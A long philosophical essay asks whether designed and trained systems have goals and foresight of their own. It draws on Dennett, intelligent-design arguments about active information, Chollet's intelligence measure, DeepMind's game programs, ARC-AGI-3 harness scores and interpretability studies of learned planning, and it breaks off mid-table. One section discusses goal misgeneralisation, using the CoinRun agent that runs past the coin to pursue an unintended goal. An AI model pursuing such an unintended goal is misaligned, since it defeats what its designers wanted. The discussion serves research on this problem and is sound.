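Dennett's main argument concerns a woman who wants to see the twenty-fifth century. The only way to live that long is to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401, and the capsule will need energy and protection for more than 400 years. She can't rely on her descendants to look after it. She could fix it in a well-chosen place, like a plant, but then it couldn't move if someone decided to build a motorway there. So she puts the capsule inside a giant robot that can move about, find energy and avoid danger.

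Because its owner will be asleep, the robot has to make its own plans. It may have to compete with other people's robots for fuel and water, or form alliances with them. It works out lesser goals that serve its main one, and some of these may take a century to achieve. It may also make bad decisions, and another robot might persuade it to give up its mission. According to Searle and Fodor, all this would only look like planning, because the robot's purposes would all derive from its owner's.

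Dennett replies that human beings are in the same position. The biologist Richard Dawkins described organisms as survival machines for their genes, and genes, like the sleeping owner, can't respond to events as they happen.

1. The robot's purposes are derived, because someone designed it to serve her own ends.
2. Natural selection designed human beings, in effect as machines for preserving their genes.
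3. If a thing gets its purposes from whatever designed it, they are derived.
4. Human purposes are therefore derived as well.
5. Human beings nevertheless have real purposes and make real plans.
6. So the robot's purposes and plans may be real even though they are derived.

The argument only removes one reason for denying that robots really plan; it doesn't prove that any of them do. Block made a similar point when he remarked that people's intelligence would still be their own if it came mainly from their parents' efforts. But parents, unlike natural selection, have minds, so the second step of the argument most needs defending.

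### Can a process without foresight give anything a purpose?

In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) wrote that he had been dumbfounded when philosophers dismissed the comparison with survival machines, since the biology behind it wasn't controversial. But someone can accept all the biology and still doubt that natural selection "designed" people in the same sense as the owner designed her robot, because the owner knew what she wanted, while natural selection, as Dennett insists, has no foresight and represents nothing.

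His defence is that selection can still favour a trait for one reason rather than another. Suppose that hearts which pump blood better also beat more loudly. Animals with such hearts leave more offspring because of the pumping, not the noise. The heart is therefore for pumping, not for making noise, although nobody chose it for either. In the same way, the cuckoo chick rolls out the eggs for a reason, though it presumably doesn't know the reason.

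This seems enough to explain what a heart is for, but it can't show that human foresight is borrowed from natural selection. Dennett calls foresight an "anticipatory power that Mother Nature wholly lacks" and treats it as a late product of evolution. When a woman takes an umbrella because she expects rain at four o'clock, evolution may explain why she dislikes getting wet. But neither her genes nor the process that shaped them represented that afternoon's rain, so she can't have borrowed her foresight from them.

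When a shipowner chooses the port and the navigator foresees a reef on the way, the navigator's goal comes from the shipowner but her foresight is her own. Likewise, if a robot predicts that a river will dry up and moves away in time, it is pursuing its owner's goal using a prediction the owner never made.

In *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines* (2006), the philosopher Bence Nanay criticizes Dennett's comparison on different grounds. He first asks whether selection explains why any individual has the traits it has. The philosopher Elliott Sober had argued that it doesn't, because selection only eliminates individuals. Suppose a mutation gives a mother sharper teeth and her daughter inherits them, while the mother's blunt-toothed brother starves. The mutation and inheritance explain the daughter's teeth, which she would have had even if her uncle had lived. Other philosophers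 disagree, especially about selection that builds up small changes over many generations, and Nanay himself has defended selection's explanatory role. He also accepts that selection may explain why a trait is common in a population, which would be enough for Dennett. He therefore concludes only that Dennett relies on a controversial claim.

In his second objection, Nanay grants that selection helps explain people's traits, but denies that this makes human intentionality derived. His shirt is white partly because he avoided spilling coffee on it that morning, but nobody would call its colour derived from his carefulness. Calling a computer's intentionality derived is a stronger claim, that the programmer's design is enough to explain what the computer is supposed to do. A corkscrew is likewise supposed to open bottles because someone designed it to.

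An explanation of what a living person's heart is for has to start with her ancestors' hearts, which natural selection favoured because they pumped blood. We can infer her heart's function from theirs only if the hearts are of the same type. Nanay considers three ways of deciding whether they are.

| What makes two organs the same type | Nanay's objection |
|---|---|
| They have the same function | This assumes the function that selection was supposed to explain |
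| They have the same shape or structure | Hearts differ between species, and a malformed heart is still a heart |
| They descend from the same ancestral organ | An eagle's wing and an ancient amphibian's foreleg do too, but one is a wing and the other a leg |

Nanay argues that counting only recent ancestors brings back the circularity, because the only way to say how recent is to ask when the organ's function changed. He concludes that a computer's intentionality is derived in a sense that a person's is not, but adds that this doesn't show that computers can't think.

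Nanay has found a real difference. A badly made corkscrew is still a corkscrew because somebody meant to make one, and nothing equivalent holds for a heart. But this difference concerns what a thing is supposed to do, so it leaves open whether a designed machine can have goals of its own besides the function its designer gave it, and trained systems suggest that it can.

### If a purpose needs an owner

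There is no mind behind natural selection, which also suggests a simpler reply to Dennett. A purpose can be borrowed only from someone who already had it. The robot's owner wanted to survive until 2401 before the robot existed, so the robot could borrow that purpose from her. Natural selection never wanted anything, so people can't have borrowed their purposes from it. Evolution caused human purposes, but they are original because nobody had them before.

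This reply accepts part of Aquinas's premise, that only something with a mind can direct a thing towards an end, and combines it with Darwin's account of where organisms came from. Dennett anticipates the reply when he asks how real human purposes could depend on the merely metaphorical purposes of genes, and admits that his robot had a foresighted engineer while human beings did not. He answers that the series of borrowings has to end somewhere. If every purpose came from an earlier purpose that someone represented, there would be no first purpose, so he thinks it is an advantage that the series ends in a process that represents nothing.

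The point about lenders is a good objection to the fourth step. If "derived" means taken from someone who already had the purpose, human purposes aren't derived from natural selection. Dennett can still say they have a cause outside the person, but few of his opponents would deny that.

However, the reply makes whether a purpose is one's own depend on remote history. Engineers can produce a robot's control program by starting with random programs, testing them automatically, copying the best with small random changes and repeating this for thousands of generations. This process has no more foresight than natural selection. If a mindless process gives rise to original purposes, the robot should have them. A critic will say that it doesn't, because an engineer set up the process and chose the test. But many religious people believe that God set up evolution. If they are right, the critic's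 rule makes human purposes derived too, and a woman would have to know whether God set up evolution before she could say whether her plan to visit her sister was her own. Aquinas avoided this problem by allowing that a tendency could be both given by God and the creature's own.

### When training produces the wrong goal

Training a neural network combines features of both kinds of design. The developers know what they want, as the robot's owner does, but the training algorithm doesn't represent their aims or predict what the finished network will do. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, therefore warns that a system trained by reinforcement learning may not adopt the reward function as its goal.

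In what researchers call goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something its designers didn't intend. The standard example is the CoinRun system that ran past the coin in a 2022 experiment.

In a simplified version, a designer trains a system on 1,000 levels with one coin in each, and gives it a point for each coin it collects. If every coin is at the right-hand end, a system that looks for coins and a system that just runs to the end will both score 1,000, so the rewards can't distinguish them. If she puts 20 of the coins where the runner misses them, the runner still scores 980. The difference in goals has no effect unless she notices the missing 20 points or training corrects for them.

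Natural selection produces similar shortcuts. Many animals have nerve circuits that respond to left-right symmetry. Dennett cites the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg's suggestion that, before people built churches and bridges, almost the only thing in nature that had this symmetry was another animal facing the viewer. The circuit is a simple way to detect that something is watching, but a church front can also trigger it. Running right was likewise a reliable way to reach the coin until the researchers moved it.

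The experiment poses a problem for another of Aquinas's claims about the archer. He says that when one thing directs another, the second tends towards whatever the first intends, so the arrow flies towards the archer's target. An arrow that misses and lands in a hedge is no exception, because it had no tendency towards the hedge. But the CoinRun system steered towards the end of the level, past the coin its designers wanted it to get. Aquinas had no need to consider a designer who builds in the wrong tendency, because he held that nature is directed by God, who doesn't make mistakes.

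It is harder to say exactly what the system's goal was. The end of the level was always on the right, so the system may have been heading for the end or just moving right. Levels that end on the left could distinguish the two. Dretske and Fodor faced the same problem with frogs, which snap at a lead pellet as if it were a fly. One can say that the frog was after a fly and made a mistake, or that it was after any small dark moving thing and got one. Dennett thinks that when the evidence supports two such descriptions equally well, there may be no further fact about which is correct. With a trained system, researchers can at least keep changing the levels to see which descriptions still fit its behavior.

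### The system's own goal, or the designer's mistake?

A goal can be given by someone else and still be one's own. Suppose a father gives his daughter a sweet every time she practises the piano, hoping that she will come to love music, but she comes to love sweets instead. The craving is hers, even though he caused it by mistake. Human beings are in a similar position if Dennett is right about their genes, since people use contraception and devote their lives to things that do nothing to preserve their genes. People still regard the love between a childless couple as the couple's own, rather than as something belonging to natural selection that went wrong.

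The CoinRun system couldn't have borrowed its goal from its designers, because they never valued running to the end of the level for its own sake. Samuel could rightly say that the goal resulted from their choices, but that would make it derived only in the sense of having a cause.

But a goal isn't the system's own just because nobody intended it. If someone writes "mild" on a shopping list when she means "milk", the list doesn't acquire a purpose of its own. The mistake has no effect until somebody reads it, whereas the CoinRun system's goal, however it is best described, controlled where the system went. In this modest sense the goal was the system's own. The intended goal would have been too if training had worked, because a system that has learned to look for coins steers itself just as much as one that has learned to run to the end.

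When many people call a goal their own, they also mean that they have thought about it and want to have it. Ward draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who thought that persons differ from other creatures in having desires about their desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting cigarettes. The girl whose parents hoped she would become a doctor may ask herself at twenty whether she wants to be one, and decide that she does. The goal came from her parents, but she has examined it and could have given it up. The CoinRun system gives no sign of being able to examine a goal and keep or reject it, whether or not its programmers intended that goal.

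Language models may come closer to having goals of their own. Ward describes a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues, who trained models on examples of risky choices. The models could then describe themselves as inclined to take risks, although the examples contained no such description. The researchers had deliberately given them this tendency, so it wasn't an unintended goal. Recognising a tendency is also easier than deciding whether to keep it, and Ward knew of no test that had shown whether AI systems could reflect on their goals and change them as a result.

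If a system passed such a test, its standards for judging its goals would still have come from training, just as the young doctor's came from her upbringing, her friends and her biology. She could never have a goal of her own if that required a standard that came from nowhere. Her decision counts as her own because she can revise what other people gave her, and a designed machine could in principle do the same.

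The CoinRun system couldn't, and its designers supplied nearly everything that led to its goal, even though they never had that goal themselves.

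## How much of a result the designer put in

The CoinRun system's designers supplied nearly everything that led to its goal, but a more exact answer requires a way to measure a designer's share. Two attempts to do this come from people with very different aims. One comes from intelligent design, a movement whose members argue that an intelligent cause best explains some features of living things. Biologists overwhelmingly reject that conclusion, but the movement's claims about computer programs can be checked separately. The other comes from the AI researcher François Chollet, who wanted a fair way to compare machines with people.

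### Meyer's argument from foresight

Stephen Meyer, a senior fellow at the Discovery Institute, the intelligent design movement's main organisation, treats foresight as the mark of a mind. He made the argument in a 2004 article in a peer-reviewed biology journal. Stokes reported in *Intelligent design study appears* that the article's critics included members of the society that publishes the journal.

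Meyer argued that natural selection can preserve a structure that already works, but can't assemble one for a future use. People can, because they can choose a distant goal and then look for a way to reach it. He concluded that a mind probably produced the structures that selection could not have. Dennett agrees that natural selection has no foresight, but the two disagree about whether any was needed to produce living things.

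Genetic algorithms seem to count against Meyer. These programs evolve solutions by random variation and automatic selection, and they often produce good designs although no step involves looking ahead. *War of the Weasels* (Thomas, 2010) quotes Meyer's reply that they succeed only by "the illicit expedient of providing the computer with a target sequence". If Meyer is right, a programmer looked ahead and hid the answer in the program.

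### WEASEL in bits

Meyer's main example was a program that the biologist Richard Dawkins described in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). Its task is to produce the 28-character line "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL" from *Hamlet*, using 26 capital letters and a space. The program starts with a random string and copies it many times with occasional errors. It keeps whichever copy most resembles the line, then copies that one. In the run Dawkins printed, it reached the line in 43 generations.

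William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher, and Robert Marks, an engineer, found a way to put a number on the accusation. Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, compare the probability $p$ that a blind search succeeds with the probability $q$ that the actual search does. They call the difference active information, and measure it in bits:

$$I_+ = \log_2 \frac{q}{p}.$$

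One of their examples is a lock with five wheels numbered 0 to 9, which has 100,000 combinations. A thief who tries eight of them at random has 8 chances in 100,000. If she gets a correct tip that every digit is even, only 3,125 combinations remain, and her chances rise to 8 in 3,125. That is 32 times better, and because $32 = 2^5$, the tip provides 5 bits of active information. If the tip is false, the active information is negative, because she would have done better to guess at random.

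For WEASEL, a single random string matches the line with probability $p = 27^{-28}$, or about 1 in $1.2 \times 10^{40}$. The program is almost certain to succeed, so $q$ is close to 1 and the active information is

$$\log_2 27^{28} = 28 \times 4.755 \approx 133 \text{ bits}.$$

*A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else* (2009) counts tries instead. One version of the program needs about 728 tries, while random typing needs about $10^{40}$, a ratio of about 124 bits. The other nine or so bits come from allowing the program 728 tries rather than one.

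Dembski and Marks write that such information comes from "the action of the programmer", not by magic. They analyse a version of Dawkins's program that freezes each letter once it is correct. Dawkins's description doesn't mention freezing, but the difference hardly affects the total because both versions nearly always succeed.

They are right about WEASEL. Dawkins typed the target line into the program, which used it at every step to decide which copy to keep. Any foresight here is his, much as the replies of Block's machine come from the people who stored them. Dawkins offered the program only to show how much faster selection is when it can build on partial successes, and he warned that evolution, unlike the program, has no distant target.

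### What the bits leave out

Active information is unreliable as a general measure of the designer's share. A one-line program that prints the *Hamlet* line also succeeds every time, so it gets the same 133 bits. The formula uses only the two probabilities, and how the program reaches the answer doesn't affect them.

Suppose a chess position offers 30 legal moves and only one wins. A blind guess succeeds once in 30 times, so a program that always finds the winning move has $\log_2 30$, or about 4.9 bits, of active information. A program that looks the move up in Shannon's dictionary of positions and one that works it out by search would both get 4.9 bits, but the dispute about foresight is about the difference between them.

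Repeated guessing also adds bits, even if the guesser knows nothing about the answer. Dembski and Marks calculate that 1,024 random guesses at a hard problem count for about ten bits more than one guess, because they make success about 1,024 times as likely.

The total also depends on what counts as a blind search. Dembski and Marks assume that every string is equally likely, following an eighteenth-century principle for cases in which nothing is known about the probabilities. They also calculate that knowing how often each letter occurs in English saves about 0.7 bits per character. If the monkey's typewriter favoured common letters accordingly, WEASEL's advantage would fall by about 20 bits, to roughly 113, without any change to the program. They note that other baselines are possible. Choosing one is reasonable for comparing two searches on the same problem, but nobody can determine the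 designer's contribution from the resulting number alone.

Ewert, Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Evolutionary Synthesis of Nand Logic*, use the measure more modestly. They examine evolutionary searches, including one that builds programs from simple logic gates, and conclude that the searches depend on information about the problem and often use it inefficiently. This finding is useful to engineers regardless of who supplied the information.

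### No free lunch

Dembski and Marks also rely on the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Suppose a search has to find a high-scoring candidate in a finite set and never checks the same one twice. All search methods, including blind guessing, do equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to the candidates.

Suppose a farmer can dig at only two of three places, each of which either has water or doesn't. There are eight possible arrangements of water. If she digs at the first place and then, if it is dry, at the second, she finds water in six of them. She also finds water in six if she goes from the first place to the third instead. A dry hole gives her no information about the other places, so no plan beats any other.

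Now suppose that the first two places lie over the same layer of rock, so that either both have water or neither does. Only four arrangements remain. Digging at the first place and then the second finds water in two of them, while digging at the first and then the third finds it in three. The second plan is better because of a pattern in the ground that nobody put there to help her.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thought the theorem correct but banal. In *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* (2005), he compares it to looking for the ace of spades in a shuffled pack spread face down, where no way of choosing the next card to turn over is better than any other.

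In his 2002 book *No Free Lunch*, Dembski had used the theorems to argue against Darwin. He claimed that if fitness is distributed at random among DNA sequences, evolution can do no better than blind search and will fail. Otherwise, he said, some intelligence must have arranged the fitnesses so that evolution would succeed.

Häggström rejects both options. Random assignment would make each sequence's fitness independent of the fitness of similar sequences, so changing one letter of a person's DNA would be as bad as replacing the whole genome with a random one. Since everyone is born with mutations, we would all be dead. In reality, similar sequences tend to have similar fitness, which allows a search by small changes to work. He thinks this needs no designer, because similar causes very often have similar effects. He adds that there is no special reason to expect uniform distributions to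 describe what nature produces, and that they seldom model physical or biological systems well.

Häggström shows that treating all possibilities equally is not neutral, because it makes learning from experience impossible. Suppose biologists test a thousand pairs of neighbouring sequences and find that the two members of each pair have almost the same fitness. Anyone would expect the next pair to match as well, but on the uniform assumption the thousand results are irrelevant to it.

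### Where the information comes from

The geneticist Joe Felsenstein and the computer scientist Tom English made a related reply in *Fitness surfaces and searches* (2015). Dembski and Marks themselves cite one of English's theorems to support their position. A follow-up, *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them* (2015), stresses that the critics never questioned the theorems. They had used a simple model to show that once organisms reproduce and differ in fitness, evolution finds fitter ones far more effectively than guessing does. So active information is present, but it doesn't follow that someone had to step in and supply it.

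Defenders of the argument can ask where the helpful pattern came from. Dembski and Marks (2010), in *The Search for a Search*, raise this question about any search that succeeds with assistance. Dembski was still defending the idea in January 2026, when ID the Future's *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins* (2026) described it as a law that searches redistribute information from existing sources. But layers of rock can be such a source. Someone who believes a mind is behind all natural regularities can say the farmer benefited from that mind's foresight, but the bits don't show this, because they would be the same without such a mind.

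The programmer still does real work. Jeavons (2022), in *The Design of Evolutionary Algorithms*, points out that WEASEL is easy partly because it stores its target and partly because it scores each letter separately, so any string can reach the target line in at most 28 improvements. If it scored whole strings by how plausible they were as something Hamlet might say about clouds and weasels, most strings and all their neighbours would score zero, and the program would have no scores to guide its search. Jeavons asks what small change could improve "YONDER CLOUD ALMOST IN CAMEL". He reports that evolutionary programs generally need a lot of adjustment before they give good results.

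*The Design Argument Revisited through Evolutionary Computation* (Lumbreras, Oviedo and Jeavons, 2026) lists what engineers have to choose, including how to encode candidates, how to combine and mutate them, and what settings to use. It also explains that nobody has to know what a good candidate looks like, because the program needs only a way to measure how good each one is. When NASA engineers evolved an antenna, for example, a simulation tested how well each shape worked.

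### A contest with no stored answer

The physicist Dave Thomas wrote a genetic algorithm to answer the complaint about stored targets. It had to solve Steiner's problem, which is to connect some fixed points with the shortest possible network of straight lines. The network may include extra junctions anywhere. Each candidate was a string of letters and digits that specified how many junctions to add, where to put them and which points to join. The program measured the total length of the lines and assigned a penalty length of 100,000 units to any network that left a point unconnected.

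Thomas chose six points for which he expected the best network to be two bowtie shapes side by side, with a total length of 1,839 units. After running the program 300 times overnight, he found much shorter networks. The best one, which he hadn't thought of, twisted the two bowties slightly and joined them in the middle.

In August 2006 Thomas published the six points online and gave readers a week to find the shortest network. Salvador Cordova, an advocate of intelligent design who had argued that the answer was already in the program's scoring rule, submitted a network that was slightly too long. Two independent genetic algorithms found the shortest one, as did fifteen people. The programs did better than Cordova and Thomas's own first guess, but no better than the most successful human solvers. TalkOrigins' *Claim CF011* cites stronger cases, in which evolved designs surpassed those people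 had produced directly.

Some of Thomas's opponents replied that "shorter is better" was itself the target, since the answer is by definition the shortest network. Thomas said this was like claiming that anyone who asks for a vehicle to carry people to the Moon has supplied the plans for Apollo. His reply is convincing, and it also applies to a chess programmer who writes the rule for checkmate.

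The accusation is sometimes justified, though. Cordova wrote his own genetic algorithm that was supposed to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 without containing the answer. Thomas found that it steered towards a fixed list, the whole numbers from 251 to 750, then added up the list and doubled the total, which gives 500,500 every time. As with WEASEL, anyone could find the target by reading the program.

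Thomas's program suggests that a good result may involve no foresight by anyone, a possibility that neither Meyer nor his critics emphasise. Thomas didn't foresee the twisted network, and neither did the program, which only compared the lengths of the networks it had and copied the shorter ones. This is a small counterexample to Meyer's inference from an improbable and useful result to a mind that foresaw it. The antenna program came much closer to foresight, because it used a simulation to predict the performance of antennas nobody had built yet and chose between shapes on that basis. Even so, the engineers who wrote the simulation needn't have foreseen the shape.

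### Chollet's measure

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) judges a system by what it does with the knowledge and practice it is given. Developers can produce skill at almost any fixed task by building in knowledge of the task, which Chollet calls priors, or by providing enormous amounts of practice, which he calls experience. A high score may therefore reflect how much of either they supplied. In people, skill at chess does suggest some broader ability, because nobody is born knowing chess and everyone has limited time to practise. Chollet thinks this association leads people to confuse the intelligence of the researchers who create a chess program with the program itself.

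He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In slightly simplified notation, a system's intelligence over a range of tasks is

$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}}\right].$$

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $T$ | A task in the chosen range |
| $\omega_T$ | How much the task counts |
| $\theta_T$ | The level of skill the system has to reach |
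| $C$ and $p_C$ | A course of training that gets it there, and the probability of that course |
| $GD_{T,C}$ | Generalisation difficulty: how much of the solution the training leaves unexplained |
| $P_T$ | Priors: how much of the solution the system contains at the start |
| $E_{T,C}$ | Experience: how much relevant information it receives during training |

Chollet measures the last three by the length of computer programs. Suppose the shortest program that solves a task is 1,000 bits long. If writing that program takes only 400 further bits once you have the untrained system, the system's priors are 0.6. Chollet measures experience similarly, by adding up how much each new piece of data reduces the number of bits still needed.

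Suppose two systems reach the same skill after the same training, with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5 and experience of 0.4. The one with priors of 0.6 has a fraction of 0.5/(0.6 + 0.4) = 0.5, while the one with priors of 0.1 has a fraction of 0.5/(0.1 + 0.4) = 1. The second system counts as twice as intelligent because its designers gave it less help.

Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system, since no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a job. But the formula shows what a fair test has to control. It also leads Chollet to a stricter kind of generalisation, in which a system handles situations that are new to both the system and its developers. Testing for this is very close to testing for borrowed foresight, because developers can't give a system foresight about a situation they never considered.

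Chollet's formula adds priors and experience together, but it matters here who supplied them. If an engineer collected a million positions from experts' games, those positions are part of the designer's share. A program that produced a million positions by playing itself is less efficient by Chollet's measure for having used them, but no designer worked out what the program could learn from them.

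### Taking human knowledge away

Between 2016 and 2019, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, came close to testing this by removing human knowledge from their game-playing programs step by step. They started with AlphaGo, which learned partly from experts' games and beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one in March 2016.

In the second game, AlphaGo's 37th move put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would normally have played closer to the edge. Some commentators thought the move was a mistake, but it proved important to AlphaGo's win. AlphaGo had calculated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play it.

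That number is better evidence than the commentators' surprise. If AlphaGo had only been imitating the human games it was trained on, it would almost certainly have played a different move. It chose this one because its search and the evaluations it had learned by playing itself rated the resulting positions highly. But its training had still included human games, so nobody could say how much of its strength came from them.

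AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go without human games, starting with almost random play against itself. At each turn its network suggested promising moves, and a search looked ahead from them and usually found a better one than the network's first choice. The researchers then trained the network to predict both the search's move and the winner of the game, which made the next search stronger. Samuel's checkers program had learned in a similar way, but with features that he had written by hand. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to none.

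AlphaZero, which followed later that year, used one method for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. It played 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, and won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It still had the rules, which it used to work out the position after each move in its search.

MuZero (2019) had to learn that part too. Its network turns the current position $o$ into a set of numbers $s_0$. A second function takes those numbers and a possible move $a$, and calculates a new set along with any immediate reward $r$. A third estimates which moves $\pi$ are promising and how good the situation is, $v$:

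$$s_0 = h(o), \qquad (r_k, s_k) = g(s_{k-1}, a_k), \qquad (\pi_k, v_k) = f(s_k).$$

The program looks ahead by applying $g$ repeatedly, without using the rules. Training adjusts all three functions so that the predicted rewards, moves and values match what happens in play. $s_k$ does not have to resemble a board. MuZero played chess and shogi about as well as AlphaZero and Go slightly better, and it also learned 57 Atari video games.

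| Program | Human games | Rules used in looking ahead | What the designers still supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Yes | Yes | Goal, search method, some hand-made features of Go |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | Yes | Goal, search method, symmetries of the board |
| AlphaZero | No | Yes | Goal, search method |
| MuZero | No | No | Goal, search method, legal moves in the actual position |

Removing something the designer supplied is more informative than counting bits, because it shows whether the program needs it. Superhuman Go didn't require human knowledge of strategy, and looking ahead didn't require a hand-written world model. Rovatsos remarks that a planner has no more foresight than the person who gave it its theory of cause and effect. That can't apply to MuZero in the same way, because nobody gave MuZero such a theory.

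However, the designers chose winning as the goal for all four programs. They also kept the look-ahead search, which they coded themselves. The programs made up for the missing knowledge with practice. Someone who played five games of Go a day would need about 2,700 years to play as many as AlphaGo Zero did in three days. By Chollet's measure, it isn't obvious that any of these programs was more intelligent than the one before.

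### When nobody explains the goal

Chollet designed his own tests to keep developers from producing skill by supplying a system with knowledge or practice. In his ARC puzzles of 2019, the test-taker sees a few examples of how one coloured grid changes into another, and must apply the same change to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to require only the kind of knowledge that young children have, such as that objects persist and can be counted.

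ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small interactive games that come without instructions. The player has to discover by experiment what the controls do, how the game responds and what counts as winning, and gets credit for doing so in few actions. MuZero, by contrast, received a score that its designers had defined for each game it practised.

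People can solve all of the games, according to the foundation's paper on the benchmark. When the benchmark was released, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%. In September, on the day OpenAI launched its new model, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gave two scores for it, 62.7% and 99.9%.

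These scores are some evidence of foresight, because a player who has to use few actions can't try everything. The games in the main test are not public, so nobody at OpenAI could have stored their solutions. But the writing that a language model learns from includes a great deal about games, and developers can also train it on similar games. In Chollet's terms, the model's priors and experience are enormous, and nobody outside the company knows how large they are. The rise in scores since March might reflect better learning, more relevant practice or both.

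### One model, two harnesses

Astra's two September scores came from the same model in different harnesses. The foundation's Standard harness treats every company's model alike. Astra scored 62.7% with it, and the foundation uses that score for comparisons. Astra scored 99.9% with the foundation's Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed to manage which information stays available to the model during a long task. OpenAI said that the model "saturates" the test. The Next Web said in its headline that the number came from a harness and not the model.

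Only the harness changed, so the extra 37 points are due to the people who built those features, at least in the sense that Astra didn't score those points without their work. But the total can't be divided into 37 points for the harness and the rest for the model, because neither can score anything without the other. A model without a harness can't even press a button. People built the Standard harness too, so 62.7% isn't the model's score by itself either. Dembski and Marks's formula doesn't help here, because the scores aren't probabilities. If they were, the better harness would be worth about two-thirds of a bit, compared with 133 bits for a program that copies out a line of Shakespeare.

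How much of the foresight came from the designer depends on what the harness contains. If OpenAI's features only preserve what the model has already found out, they can improve its results, but any prediction about what a move will do still has to come from the model. If the harness included advice such as "look for a key that matches the door", an engineer would have anticipated part of the solution, just as Samuel did when he chose which features of a checkers position his program could consider.

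Running other models in the same harness would help show how much the harness contributed. If a much weaker model also scored nearly 100%, the harness would probably be supplying the ability that the games are supposed to test. If the weaker model failed, Astra would have to be contributing something that the harness couldn't supply. The harness is ordinary software, so investigators can also read it to see whether it contains advice, which they can't do with the model's weights.

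## Whether trained systems plan ahead, and what they predict that no one told them

Researchers can record a trained network's activations, the numbers it computes while working on a particular input, even though nobody can simply read its weights. They can also change those numbers and see what happens, which gives them a way to find out whether the network represents the future and acts on it or only repeats patterns that look like planning.

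### Reading activations and changing them

Researchers probe a network by recording its activations on many inputs and training a much simpler program, called a probe, to predict some fact from those activations. If a probe can use a chess network's activations to predict where a piece will land two moves later, the activations contain information about that move.

The network may not use that information, though. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. When it reaches 40, a probe could easily predict that 46 will come three steps later, but the model isn't planning to reach 46.

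In an intervention, researchers change some of the network's activations and observe the output. They might run the network on two inputs and copy a few activations from the second run into the first. If the first run's output then shifts towards the second's, the copied activations affected that output. Researchers also have to try unrelated or random changes for comparison, because a large enough disturbance will alter almost any network's behaviour.

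A probe can provide evidence that a network represents a possible future state, but only an intervention can show that the network uses that representation to choose what to do.

### A chess network without its search

Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, normally combines a neural network with a look-ahead search that its programmers wrote. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network without the search. The network passes a position through 15 layers of calculation and picks a move, without trying out moves on a copy of the board.

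The researchers wanted positions that are hard to judge at a glance, so they started with about 900,000 chess puzzles and kept some 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker version didn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. A network that picks the knight move because of the checkmate should be using information about h4 before any piece has moved there.

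The network keeps separate activations for each square. Jenner and colleagues altered one detail of each position, ran the network on the altered version, and copied the activations for one square at a time into the original run. Copying the layer 10 activations for the square where the player's second move would land reduced the probability of the right move, on average, by the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

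They also found a route that carries information from the later square back to the earlier one. They blocked it by setting to zero just one of the about 1.5 million numbers that control how information moves between squares. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this reduced the probability of the right move by at least the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 18%. A probe predicted where the player's second move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

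These were unusually difficult positions, and the experiments didn't test whether the network compares several lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found evidence that it does, and that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks ahead varies a lot by position.

There is a good argument for crediting the programmers with the foresight, because this network learned from the results of a search they wrote for an earlier version of Leela. But those results only recorded which moves the search favoured. Training had to produce some way of getting from a position to a good move, and nobody specified that it should involve looking ahead.

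The network also doesn't always play the right move when it finds it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, passed activations from its intermediate layers straight to the stage that picks the move, to see what it would have played at that point. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the right move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. The network still showed all the signs of look-ahead on these puzzles. Most of them required a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. When the researchers shifted its activations away from a preference for safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

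Finding look-ahead in a network supports the view that the predicting happens inside the system, but it doesn't prove that look-ahead produced any particular move. A chess player can work out that a queen sacrifice leads to checkmate, then lose her nerve and play something else.

### A planner that nobody wrote

Leela's network had the results of a search to learn from. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a system whose designers gave it neither a search nor a world model. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player walks around an 8-by-8 grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push into a corner can make the level impossible to solve. The system learned from reward over 250 million steps.

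The researchers guessed that a system that planned would track, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Probes predicted both far more accurately from the system's activations than from the board alone. Drawn on the grid, these predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the system sometimes replaced a route that wouldn't work with a longer one that would.

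To test whether the system was following these routes, the researchers designed levels with a short route, which the system normally took, and a long one. They then added two patterns to its activations, one that the probe associated with never using the short route and one associated with setting off along the long route.

| What the researchers changed | System took the long route | With random patterns instead |
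|---|---|---|
| The player's route | 98.8% | 27.8% |
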